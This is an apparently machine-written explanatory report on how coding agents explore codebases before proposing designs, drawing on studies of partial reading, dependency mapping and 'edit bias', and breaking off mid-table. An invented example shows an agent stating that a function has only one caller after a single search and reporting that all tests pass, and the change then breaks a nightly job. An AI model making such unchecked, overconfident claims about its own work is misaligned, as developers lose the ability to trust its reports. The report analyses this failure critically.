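# How coding agents propose designs before understanding a codebase, and how fluent explanations affect verification

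## How a coding agent comes to propose a design

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly calling tools to search, read, edit and run code. A scaffold, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is the program around the model that supplies its tools and prompts and carries out its actions. People give these agents bug reports, feature requests and questions about how a system works, and often get back a design proposal, a statement of how the system should change. It may be a plan, an architectural recommendation, or a patch with its rationale.

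An agent can write a design proposal after reading a small part of the system, and the proposal may read as well as one based on a week's study. This raises the questions of how much agents examine before they propose or change something, and whether their statements about it are correct. It also raises the question of whether a fluent explanation leads readers to verify more or less. Fluency is how clear, well organised and assured a text reads, whether or not it is correct. Verification is checking a claim against something other than its own wording, such as source code, a test run or a measurement.

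### The agent loop

The basic cycle is simple, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI. The scaffold takes the user's request and joins it to general instructions, a list of available tools and a short note on the environment, such as the current directory. Apart from any instruction file that the project's developers have written, this first prompt contains nothing about the code. Users don't usually fill the gap either. Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025), in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, collected 48 prompts from 16 students and developers, and only six described a file or module structure. (The study was small and its tools are old by now.)

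The model then produces either a tool call or a final message. If it produces a tool call, such as a search for a function name, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls. The model's only information about the repository is the text accumulated in the prompt and whatever it retained from training.

The context window limits the length of that text. It is the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in one query, counting both input and output. Django, a widely used Python web framework, comes to 6.2 million tokens, six times the largest context window in production, according to *Stratum* (2026). So agents read a codebase in pieces. One scaffold's prompt, reproduced in *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026), recommends reading 100 to 250 lines at a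 time and sets a maximum of 400.

The steps a coding agent takes between its first search and its last message vary with the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit the code, and run the tests again. The guide also says that Claude "sees your whole project", which is true in the sense that the agent can open any file in it, but only the files it opens enter the context window.

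Some of what the agent reads doesn't stay in its context. When the context window fills up, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, and details of code are presumably at similar risk. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) reports experiments that supplied or withheld particular facts before an edit. A fact helped only while it was still in the context.

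The loop ends when the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and tool outputs in one run. Claude Code saves it as a plain-text file on the user's machine.

Partial reading is not a fault in itself. *Stratum* also examined 752 bug-fix commits in Django, Flask and scikit-learn. The median fix edited two files, and the edited files, plus every file they import or are imported by, made up 2.7% to 9.9% of the repository's code. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) told models in advance the correct place to edit. His tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked GitHub issues that uses hidden tests to score each patch. On the 70 tasks that spanned several files, models did not resolve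 significantly more issues when the rest of each file was outlined than when it was deleted (p = 0.75).

But Sam-Bodden's models were given the right location. An agent at work has to find the few per cent of the code it needs, and nobody tells it when it has found all of it. A written overview of the repository doesn't seem to solve this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) counted the steps agents took before they first touched a file that the real fix had modified, and concluded that developers' context files were not effective as overviews.

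### Why a plan can come at any step

A language model continues whatever text it receives, so an agent can produce a plan on any pass through the loop, whether it has read forty files or none. Codex has a tool for plans, `update_plan`. In the definition that Bolin prints, the only required field is the plan. There is an optional field for an explanation, but no field for the files the plan is based on.

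A coding agent can write just as fluently about code it has barely read. From a file name like `retry_queue.py` alone, it can write a competent paragraph about what the module probably does, because retry queues resemble one another and the model's training text described many of them. The paragraph will often be right, but this particular file may differ from the typical retry queue.

An ordinary scaffold does not test whether the agent has read enough. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops work on a normal prompt when it judges that it has finished or needs more context, and the result is "something it believes works". The optional `/goal` command adds a second model, which checks a condition set by the user before the loop may end. That condition usually concerns the result, such as a number of passing tests, and an agent can meet it without reading most of the system.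 In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that the decision to go ahead rests entirely on the agent's judgement. They define premature commitment as editing or submitting before examining the evidence that would justify it. The loop also allows edit bias, which is proposing code changes in answer to a question that calls for understanding the existing design.

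### Plan mode

Several products separate planning from editing. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in Claude Code in which the agent reads files, runs shell commands to explore, and writes a plan without changing the source. The scaffold blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work with few interruptions, approve it and review each edit, or have the agent keep planning. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement for the Junie agent, with a design document that records the scope, the key decisions and the reasoning behind them. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent begins implementing immediately in the default mode but can only read, search and ask questions in plan mode.

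Plan mode guarantees that the agent writes a plan and a person approves it before editing starts. It doesn't guarantee any amount of reading, since the model still decides when the plan is ready. The person approving sees mostly the plan, where a section based on four files looks the same as one based on a file name. One Claude Code setting adds an option to approve the plan and clear the planning context in the same step, which keeps the conclusions but removes the file contents they were based on. The scaffold with the 400-line cap handles the handover more cautiously. Its prompt instructs the agent in the editing phase to treat the earlier phase's plan as a strong starting point, "not as an authority", and to check nearby code and call paths when the issue requires it.

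### An invented example: the missing caller

Suppose an online shop has a function that turns text into a price. (This case is made up, and small on purpose.)

```python
# pricing/parse.py
def parse_price(text):
    """Return the price in cents, or None if text is not a price."""

# checkout/cart.py
price = parse_price(field)

# imports/nightly.py
from pricing.parse import parse_price as to_cents

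for row in supplier_rows:
    cents = to_cents(row["price"])
    if cents is None:
        continue    # blank row, skip it
```

A developer asks for clearer errors when a customer enters a bad price. The agent opens `pricing/parse.py`, then looks for calls by searching the repository for `parse_price(`, with the opening bracket. The search returns the definition, its unit tests and the line in `checkout/cart.py`, but misses the nightly import, which calls the function under another name. The agent proposes that `parse_price` raise an error instead of returning `None`, and that the cart catch the error and show a message. It explains that returning `None` hides mistakes, and says the change is contained because the function has only one caller. The agent makes the edit, updates the unit test that expected `None`, runs the test suite and reports that everything passes. That night the import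 crashes because `parse_price` raises an error on a blank row in the supplier's file.

A reader can easily confuse the agent's claim, its trajectory and the outcome. The claim is the agent's statement that the function has a single caller. The trajectory shows that the agent examined three files and ran one search, whose pattern could not match a renamed import. The outcome is what happened when the code ran, which was that the tests passed in the afternoon and the nightly job crashed. Somebody who read only the claim would have had no reason to worry, but a reader of the trajectory could have noticed the gap in the search without running anything. Running the nightly job on a file with a blank row would also have exposed the problem, even to someone who had read neither the claim nor the trajectory.

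If the nightly import did not exist, the agent's sentence about a single caller would be true, even though the agent had checked it no better. If the supplier never sent a blank row, the broken import could run for months without a visible failure. A trajectory records that text entered the context window, but not whether the agent used it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that every configuration it studied opened at least 98.9% of its own earlier functions that a new task called for, yet reused only 67.0% to 86.4% of them. Even if the agent in the example had opened `imports/nightly.py`, it might have passed over the check for `None` and written the same proposal.

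### How exploration varies

Agents differ considerably in how much they explore a codebase, and when. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified from 126 configurations, each pairing a model with one of 43 scaffolds. They summarised each configuration by 16 behavioural features and used a clustering algorithm to sort the configurations into five groups. In the table, a turn is one model call with the action and output that follow.

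| Pattern | Configurations | Median turns | Share of exploration in first quarter of run | Issues resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| Compact, linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| Compact, front-loaded | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

An agent that spread its searching and reading evenly over a run would do 25% of it in the first quarter. The long, exploratory group does less than that in the first quarter and keeps searching and reading throughout the run. The compact, front-loaded group does nearly all of its searching and reading in roughly the first three or four turns. After that, it will probably not find a caller it missed unless a test fails.

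The data don't support reading the last column as a ranking of habits, because the study is observational and the groups differ in their models as well as in their behaviour. The number of groups was also partly a choice. Four groups had a better clustering score than five (0.40 against 0.32), but Ma and colleagues kept five to separate agents that locate the code first from agents that alternate edits and tests. The models are also mostly old. The scaffold comparison used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. With the model held fixed, changing the scaffold still produced large differences in every kind of action they measured, so how a model explores often depends partly on the program around it.

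Ma and colleagues also tested the rule that an agent should explore before its first edit. In most configurations they could not estimate the rule's effect, mainly because the runs hardly varied in whether they followed it. Among the 40 configurations where they could, following the rule was associated with success in 26 and with failure in 12, and the average association was close to zero (0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1). By contrast, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* cites a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção of 9,374 trajectories, in which successful agents gathered context before editing. The difference may be partly due to how exploration was measured. Ma and colleagues count any exploring action, so the agent in the invented example satisfied the rule, and even a bare `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, would be enough.

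### Theories of a program, and early guesses

More reading might not have been enough. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the real product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world matters it handles, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand fits the existing program. In one of Naur's cases, a second team extending a compiler had the full source text, ample documentation and advice from the original team. Several of its proposals still ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and added patches that the original team thought would ruin the structure. On Naur's view, then, even a trajectory in which an agent read everything would not establish that it understood the program. His criteria do suggest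 asking the agent why a part is as it is and what else depends on it.

But research on human designers suggests that an early proposal need not be a failure. Jane Darke interviewed architects about housing they had designed, and reported in *The Primary Generator and the Design Process* (1979) that they tended to fix on a simple idea early and use it to find out what the problem was. In *Designing the Design Process* (1990), Raymonde Guindon observed that experienced software designers also jumped to partial solutions before settling the requirements, then went back to them. A proposal likewise guides a coding agent's search by suggesting which callers to look for.

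So an early proposal is harmless as a hypothesis, but it causes problems when somebody treats it as checked. In the shop example, the agent could have proposed the same design on the same evidence while stating that it had found one direct call and had not yet looked for renamed imports. The developer would then have known which search to run next.

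## How much of an architecture agents map within a limited search: Theory of Code Space

The agent in the shop example missed one of two callers. Measuring how much agents miss in general requires a complete list of a system's dependencies, which real codebases rarely have. In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) therefore used a program to generate codebases along with a complete list of their dependencies. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and Sapunov calls its results preliminary.

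### The test

Each codebase is a small Python program that passes data through a series of processing stages, as a log processor might. The three codebases have 27, 30 and 27 modules (Python files), with 70, 84 and 70 dependencies among them. The file names reveal little about what the files do, since a stage has a name like `mod_a.py` instead of `extract.py`. Some files are leftovers that the pipeline never uses.

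An agent gets 20 actions, each of which can open a file, search for a string, or inspect a single function's signature and description. A search returns file names and line numbers but no code, so reading what it found takes another action. After every three actions, the test program prompts the agent to describe the architecture in JSON, a structured text format. The agent lists the modules, their purposes and their dependencies, gives a confidence for each dependency, and names the regions it hasn't explored. These prompts don't count against the 20 actions. Sapunov calls this written description the agent's belief.

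The answer key contains four types of dependency:

- An import is a statement in one file that names another file it uses. Imports make up about 67% of the dependencies.
- A runtime call is a call from code in one module to a function in another (17%). Finding one usually means reading the body of a function.
- Registry wiring (9%) is a connection made through configuration. One module reads a list of names from a file and loads those modules while the program runs, so there is no import statement to find.
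- A data flow (7%) connects two modules when the output of one becomes the input of the other. To find it, an agent has to understand the code that runs the stages in order.

About a third of the dependencies are therefore invisible to a tool that only follows imports.

A stated dependency counts as correct only if its source file, target file and type all match the key. Precision is the share of stated dependencies that are correct. Recall is the share of existing dependencies that the agent stated. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R) and is low whenever either is low.

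Sapunov ran six models and, for comparison, three simple programs that use no language model. One opens files at random, one follows imports from file to file, and one opens configuration files first, then follows imports. The last four columns of the table give recall for each type of dependency.

| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Imports | Runtime calls | Registry wiring | Data flows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
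| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.782 | 0.597 | 0.676 | 69% | 15% | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.983 | 0.502 | 0.664 | 56% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.642 | 0.373 | 0.470 | 47% | 18% | 37% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.764 | 0.212 | 0.321 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.242 | 12% | 8% | 53% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.897 | 0.080 | 0.147 | 11% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Program: configuration first | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.577 | 58% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
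| Program: random files | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Program: follow imports | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.293 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the best simple program, by 9 or 10 F1 points. The four Gemini models scored below a program that opens files at random.

### Nearly every statement true, half the dependencies missing

Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision of 0.983 and recall of 0.502 give an F1 of about 0.66. On a codebase with 70 dependencies, a model with those rates would state about 36, of which 35 would be correct, and miss another 35.

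Suppose Claude then wrote a design proposal from that map, and every sentence in it was true. A careful reviewer might find each stated dependency in the source and trust the proposal, but would have checked only its precision. A dependency that the proposal leaves out may well be the one that the change breaks, and checking the stated ones won't reveal it. To find it, the reviewer has to list everything in the code that uses the module and compare that list with the proposal. The more dependents a module has, the less likely the map is to include them all. If a module has four dependents, and each independently has an even chance of appearing on the map, all four will appear only about one time in sixteen.

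Such a proposal becomes false when it includes a word like "only". "Nothing else uses this function" is a claim about the whole codebase, and an agent that has found half the dependencies has little basis for it. Sapunov didn't ask for such claims, so the benchmark can't measure how often agents make them.

The limit on actions explains part of the missing half. Within 20 actions the models opened between 11 and 15 files on average, about half of each codebase. Claude and the random program each opened 13, and found 56% and 55% of the imports respectively. Most of the imports that Claude missed were probably in files it never opened, and a higher limit would have helped. The random program's F1 rose from 0.06 with 10 actions to 0.63 with 25. A coding agent at work seldom has such a tight limit, but it usually faces far more code. Sapunov says in *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code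 They're Working With?* (2026), a plain-language account of the benchmark, that real codebases are 10 to 100 times the size of these.

Gemini 3 Flash opened 12 files, nearly as many as Claude, but reported 11% of the imports. It must have had many more import statements in its context than it wrote down, so unopened files don't explain its results.

### Calls and data flows

No model found more than 18% of the runtime calls. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude each found about 6 of the 39 across the three codebases. Gemini 3.1 Pro found half of the 16 data flows and GPT-5.3-Codex found 5, while the other four models found none. Claude had read the code that runs the stages and still reported no data flow. According to Sapunov, an agent also has to open the stages themselves to see what passes between them. The two leading models each found all 19 registry links in the configuration, as did the simple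 program that looks in configuration files first.

Runtime calls and data flows matter a great deal to a design proposal because they show what behaviour a change can break. In the shop example, an import statement would have shown that the nightly job used `parse_price`, but only the call, with its check for `None`, would have shown that the job relied on getting `None` back.

The low figures for calls probably overstate how much a reader of the maps would miss, though. Two files can have both an import and a call between them, and a map that lists only the import still points the reader to the right file. Some errors also came from uncertainty about what to report. Sapunov checked 40 false dependencies from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that only two were invented. In 45% of the 40, the model had mixed up imports and calls, often by reporting both for the same piece of code. Another 22% involved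 files that the answer key didn't count as components. The matching is also strict, so an answer that names `base.py::StageBase` where the key has `base.py` gets no credit.

The prompt greatly affected the scores. Each codebase also contains 15 or 16 planted design rules, such as a rule that one module may reach another only through a given interface. Every model scored zero on these rules with Sapunov's first prompt. After Sapunov added definitions and worked examples, Claude reached an F1 of 0.78 and GPT-5.3-Codex 0.74, under a looser form of matching. The new prompt also raised dependency F1 by 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.11 for GPT-5.3-Codex, but by only 0.03 for Claude. Each model ran only once on each codebase, so the order of the models in the table could easily change.

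### Exploring compared with reading everything

An agent that explores a codebase may choose its files badly. Sapunov tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when they received the whole codebase at once. Gemini's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but GPT's fell from 0.68 to 0.46, with a drop on each of the three codebases. Sapunov suggests that 27 to 30 files at once were too many for GPT.

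Part of GPT's advantage from exploring may come from writing repeated maps. The exploring agent writes a map every three actions and keeps its earlier maps in the context, whereas the agent that receives everything writes only one. Sapunov also had GPT explore and write a single map at the end, which gave an F1 of 0.54. In this fairer comparison, exploring beats reading everything by 8 points instead of 22, and GPT's scores varied by more than 8 points between codebases.

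GPT seems to have benefited a good deal from its own notes. On one codebase, a more structured request exposed gaps in its map. It then opened four more stage modules, and its F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Keeping the maps in context made no real difference to how well Gemini mapped dependencies, though it helped with the design rules. Both models did worse when they wrote maps that the test program then deleted from the context than when they wrote none along the way. An ordinary scaffold doesn't require a map every three actions, so GPT may understand a codebase less well in normal work than its place in the table suggests.

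When Sapunov supplied the best-connected files, GPT's score rose to 0.74 and Gemini's to 0.64. Sapunov attributes the improvement to better file selection. But the models received 20 files in that condition and had opened only 14 or 15 when exploring on their own, so some of the gain may come from reading more. Gemini also scored higher with the record of what GPT had read (0.56) than with its own exploration (0.47). Sapunov suggests that having to make decisions interfered with Gemini's reasoning, but GPT may just have picked better files.

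### Maps that lost correct entries

The agents wrote a map every three actions, so Sapunov could see whether a correct dependency stayed in later maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.33 after nine actions and then lost 12 correct dependencies from one map to the next. Each map from Gemini 3 Flash covered only the three to five components it had examined most recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro steadily built up its map of one codebase, but its final map of another had no dependencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro, never lost a correct dependency.

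The most likely reason is that some models wrote each map from scratch instead of updating the previous one. Sapunov acknowledges that a model may also retain more than it writes. But a developer who asks for a plan gets only what the model writes, and these results suggest that an agent's latest account of a system isn't always its most complete.

An agent could make up for an incomplete map by marking the parts it was unsure of. Sapunov defines a measure for this called expected calibration error. It sorts the stated dependencies into five groups by confidence and compares each group's confidence with how often its dependencies were correct. Sapunov reports no results for it, so it is unclear whether the models' confidence was any guide to their errors. The measure could not detect omissions in any case, because a dependency that the agent never wrote down has no confidence attached. Agents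 also had to list unexplored regions, which might have been more useful to a reader, but Sapunov gives no score for those lists either.

### Taking the local clues out of real repositories

These results all come from three synthetic codebases that share one architectural pattern and one programming language, with uninformative file names and no documentation. Real repositories are larger and messier, but their names and comments help an agent navigate the code.

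*REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested how much agents depend on such help, starting from the real repositories in SWE-bench Verified. On the unmodified issues, successful agents often read very little. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it resolved, and no more than three in 88.0%.

Li and colleagues then rearranged the code around each bug without changing what the program did. They routed imports through a chain of four intermediate files. They renamed the file that needed fixing, replaced it with a folder that had the old name and forwarded to the renamed file, and added near-copies of the file as decoys. They also moved constants from the code into JSON files. They ran the original tests on the rearranged code, with and without the known fix, to confirm that the behaviour was intact and the issue still solvable.

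Across eight models in the same simple scaffold, the average share of issues resolved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files read rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held up best, falling from 75.2% to 63.2%, while GPT-4.1 fell from 38.4% to 18.2%. The agents responded to the missing clues by reading more, but this didn't make up for the loss. In the recorded runs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, searches and reads became more likely to be followed by another search or read, and less likely to be followed by an edit.

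Li and colleagues also turned the rearrangements into new tasks, such as restoring a missing link in an import chain or working out which of several similar files the program runs. Average success on these was 25.3%. They compare this with 66.8% on the original issues, but most of the tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure a drop in one ability. The issues whose known fix spans several files give a cleaner comparison because the task stayed the same. On those, the eight models' average fell from about 35% to 18%.

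Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to organise what they read into a usable structure. As evidence, they gave two models a short description of how the repositories had been rearranged, without saying which file to edit. GPT-5's success rate at restoring import chains rose from 11% to 82%. But the description also included facts that no newcomer would guess, such as the presence of decoy files, and it would have helped a human developer too. Their other remedy is more practical for a real team. One agent explores and writes a summary of the relevant files, how they relate, what it ran to confirm this and what remains unclear, and a second agent makes the change. This improved all four models they tried on every type of task, though the separate exploration added work to each task.

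Familiarity may also explain the drop. SWE-bench Verified draws on well-known open-source projects, so a model may remember where things are. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026) tests agents on repositories that a program rewrites at evaluation time, again without changing their behaviour. The share of issues that agents solved on the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the additional ones were spent exploring and locating code, with few spent editing or testing. We would expect this if agents normally search less because they already know the layout. They wouldn't have that advantage on a private codebase, and *REPOMIRAGE* can't separate the loss of that knowledge from a weakness in reasoning across files.

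### Scoring the search itself

*REPOMIRAGE* mostly scores what an agent does after it has searched. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) scores the search alone, using 848 real issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages. The average repository had 759 files and about 180,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The agent receives an issue and returns the five regions of code it considers most relevant, each a range of lines in one file. It does not have to write a fix.

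Zhang and colleagues built the answer key for each issue from at least two runs in which other agents had solved it, keeping the lines that all of those runs had read. A language model then proposed additions, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The keys average 1,578 lines across 4.3 files.

Running on GPT-5.4, five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, reached 64% to 68% of the files in the answer key but only 14% to 19% of the lines. Five well-chosen regions could cover 95% of the lines, so the limit of five didn't cause the low line coverage. Swapping in other models changed the scores but didn't close the gap between files and lines.

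The 15% recall isn't comparable to Claude's 50% on the synthetic code. Agents in *SWE-Explore* list what they consider most relevant, and may have read much more. The key also includes lines that successful agents read but may not have needed. In one example, an overflow bug in the scikit-learn library, Claude Code returned 15 of the key's 26 lines. The remaining 11 immediately follow line 859, where Claude Code's region ends. The other four general agents stopped at the same line, so it is probably the end of the faulty function, and the 11 lines after it may have had little to do with the fix.

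Even so, *SWE-Explore* supports part of the reading from *Theory of Code Space*. On real code too, agents tend to find the right area and leave out much of what surrounds it. But their precision was well below the near-perfect level in *Theory of Code Space*. Only 49% to 60% of the lines that the general agents returned were in the key, or 74% to 83% when the key also included lines that at least one successful run had read. The agents also returned places to look, not statements of how modules depend on each other. None of these studies tested whether Claude's stated dependencies would be as reliable on a real repository as on a generated one.

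Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the omissions mattered. On 150 of the issues, they showed the same repair agent only the regions that each explorer had chosen. The agent resolved 48.0% of the issues with Claude Code's regions, 50.3% with Codex's and 59.7% with those in the answer key. It resolved 59.3% with the regions from CoSIL, a specialised search tool that tends to return whole files and had covered 79% of the lines in the key.

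## Architecture questions answered with code changes: the RepoProbe benchmark

An agent can open the right files and still answer poorly, because it may propose a code change when the developer needed an explanation. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure this habit, called edit bias. The researchers asked 20 models 500 questions about 50 open-source repositories and compared the answers with ones that developers had accepted. The benchmark appeared in August 2026, and most of the models date from late 2025 or early 2026.

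### What a bug report gives away

Most benchmarks for coding agents, including SWE-bench Verified, start from bug reports. Yang and colleagues argue that such reports let an agent take a shortcut. Many contain an error log or a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the program failed, with file names and line numbers. An agent can go straight to the last file listed, add a check for a bad value and pass the tests without learning where it came from.

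Research on SWE-bench Verified supports part of this argument. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) labelled the information in the 441 issues that report bugs. Only 14% pointed to a line of code, 18% to a function and 5% to a file. They then took 65 reports that contained every main kind of information, deleted one kind at a time, and ran GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on each version. Removing clues to the bug's location lowered the odds of success (successes divided by failures) to 0.78 times their original value, which could be chance (p = 0.20). Removing suggested fixes lowered them to 0.65 times (p = 0.03), and removing both lowered them to 0.42 times. So these agents could often fix a bug without being given its location if the report still hinted at the repair.

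Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked at which issues were solved by all or none of the ten best submissions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. Among issues whose fixes were probably missing from the models' training data, all ten submissions solved 61 and all ten failed 25. Of the 61 solved issues, 49 needed changes to only one file, and 21 came with a hint at the solution. None of the 25 failed issues had a hint, and 15 needed changes to several files. Issues with hints may also have been easier in other ways, but the deletions by Bruno and colleagues suggest that the hints themselves matter.

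Wu and colleagues also found 30 issues that all ten submissions failed even though the models had probably seen the fixes in training. In 16 of these, the models looked for the bug in the wrong place, usually because the report didn't say where it was. Yang and colleagues therefore seem to overstate how often a bug report gives away the location. They have a better case that a correct patch may owe a lot to the person who wrote the report, who has sometimes already worked out what is wrong.

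### Questions from discussion threads

GitHub Discussions is a forum attached to a repository, where people mostly ask how to do something or why the software behaves as it does. Yang and colleagues chose popular repositories created since January 2024, to lower the chance that models had memorised them, and collected 5,233 answered threads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the threads about understanding code and added a summary of any relevant linked pages. Automatic checks left 1,107 candidates. Expert annotators discarded more than half, mostly because a model could answer them without the repository.

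The repositories used for the final 500 questions average about 1,200 files and 380,000 lines of code, roughly 40 times as many files as the synthetic codebases in *Theory of Code Space*. Every model ran in Claude Code with access to the repository.

Each answer can earn up to ten points. Nine are for knowledge, divided among one to four facts from the accepted answer, some of which allow partial credit. The tenth is for clarity and organisation, and an answer loses it for incoherent structure or severe hallucination (invented content). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the grading checklists and also graded the answers as an LLM judge, with no human graders. It had to write its reasons for each item before choosing from a fixed set of marks.

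The questions fall into three categories: architecture, business logic (what the program does and how data moves through it), and implementation details. The 20 models averaged 53.8% on architecture, 52.3% on business logic and 51.2% on implementation details, so architecture wasn't especially hard for them. The scores below cover all three categories.

### Clear answers and complete ones

The table lists the seven models with the highest overall scores. An answer is perfect if it earns all ten points. The last column shows the share of perfect answers divided by the share of answers that earned the clarity point.

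| Model | Overall | Knowledge | Clarity | Perfect answers | Perfect, as a share of clear answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 60.3% | 84.7% | 26.0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 57.6% | 85.6% | 24.2% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2% | 58.3% | 78.2% | 27.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.1% | 56.2% | 75.1% | 23.1% | 31% |
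| Grok 4.20 | 56.8% | 54.8% | 75.0% | 23.4% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 21.8% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 earned the clarity point on 84.7% of its answers, and 26.0% were perfect, meaning they satisfied everything on the checklist. Because a perfect answer must include the clarity point, about 31% of the clear answers were perfect.

The same figures show that GPT-5.2's clear but imperfect answers earned at most 58% of the knowledge marks on average. Perfect answers contribute 26.0 points to the model's average knowledge score of 60.3%, which leaves 34.3 points for all other answers. Clear but imperfect answers made up 58.7% of all answers, so even if they earned all 34.3 points, they would average 58%.

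Clarity is a single yes-or-no point that most reasonable prose will earn, while the judge grades knowledge in parts. Subtracting the knowledge score of 60.3 from the clarity score of 84.7 therefore doesn't measure the gap between clarity and correctness. A model whose answers were all tidy and contained 60% of the required facts would score 100% for clarity and 60% for knowledge, though its only fault would be incompleteness.

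The clarity point doesn't purely measure fluency, because an answer can also lose it for serious fabrications. Models that did well on clarity also tended to do well on knowledge, and Qwen3-Max came last on both, with 39.3% on clarity and 26.1% on knowledge. Yang and colleagues don't report whether a given model's clearer answers were also its more correct ones, which a developer would need to know before treating good prose as a sign of good research. How clear explanations affect people's checking is a separate question that requires experiments on people.

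An answer is "perfect" if it contains every item on the checklist, which was drawn from one accepted reply. A correct answer that used a different approach could lose marks, so the share of fully satisfactory answers may be higher than 26%. But *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a set of 15 coding questions, produced a similar pattern. Its best model, Grok 4, earned 69.29% of the marks, yet no model answered more than two questions completely correctly in every trial. On average, 58.3% of responses contained a false statement.

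### The log folder and the symlink

Yang and colleagues illustrate edit bias with a question about adk-python, Google's toolkit for building agents. A user asked whether a setting could be added for the folder where the program saves its logs. The user wanted this because the program kept failing on Windows with error 1314 when Windows blocked it from creating a symlink, a file-system entry that points to another file.

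GPT-5.2 answered yes and wrote a long plan for a `log_dir` setting, with a new command-line flag and edits to `cli_tools_click.py`. The plan was plausible, and the setting might well have worked as described, but a user who chose another folder would have seen the same error, because the program would still have tried to create a symlink there.

The error comes from the user's rights on the machine, whatever folder the logs are in. Sun (2021), in *Add a section to Windows FAQ explaining os.symlink*, notes that an administrator can grant the symlink privilege to an account or a group, and that it takes effect only after a fresh login. Python 3.8 and later can also create symlinks without the privilege if the machine is in Windows' developer mode, but Sun advises against relying on this for regular applications. The reply that the user accepted avoids the privilege altogether by making a copy.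 In outline, with invented variable names:

```python
os.symlink(log_file, link_path)      # fails without the Windows privilege
shutil.copy2(log_file, link_path)    # an ordinary copy, no privilege needed
```

An agent could have caught the mistake by searching the repository for `symlink` and checking whether the program would still reach this call with the new setting. GPT-5.2's answer met none of the listed requirements, which were to identify the missing privilege, address it, and replace the symlink with a copy.

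The case is a good example of a wrong diagnosis but a weaker example of "edit bias", because the accepted reply is also a code change, though a much smaller one. GPT-5.2 did what the user literally asked, and the user had already guessed at a solution. An error message also prompted the question, so it resembles a bug report more than an inquiry about architecture. The paper gives a better example of edit bias, in which a model refactors core source code when a small configuration change would have been enough.

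The accepted reply has a weakness, because a copy of the log, unlike a symlink, doesn't reflect later changes to the log. Some maintainers might prefer to skip the symlink on Windows, which would also stop the crash, but an answer that suggested this would have failed the check for a copy.

### How many low scores came from edit bias

To count edit bias, Yang and colleagues took answers that scored below 60% and had Gemini 3 Flash assign each to one of five categories.

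| Failure | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini 3 Pro | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinterpretation: finds the code but analyses it wrongly | 29.2% | 43.0% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
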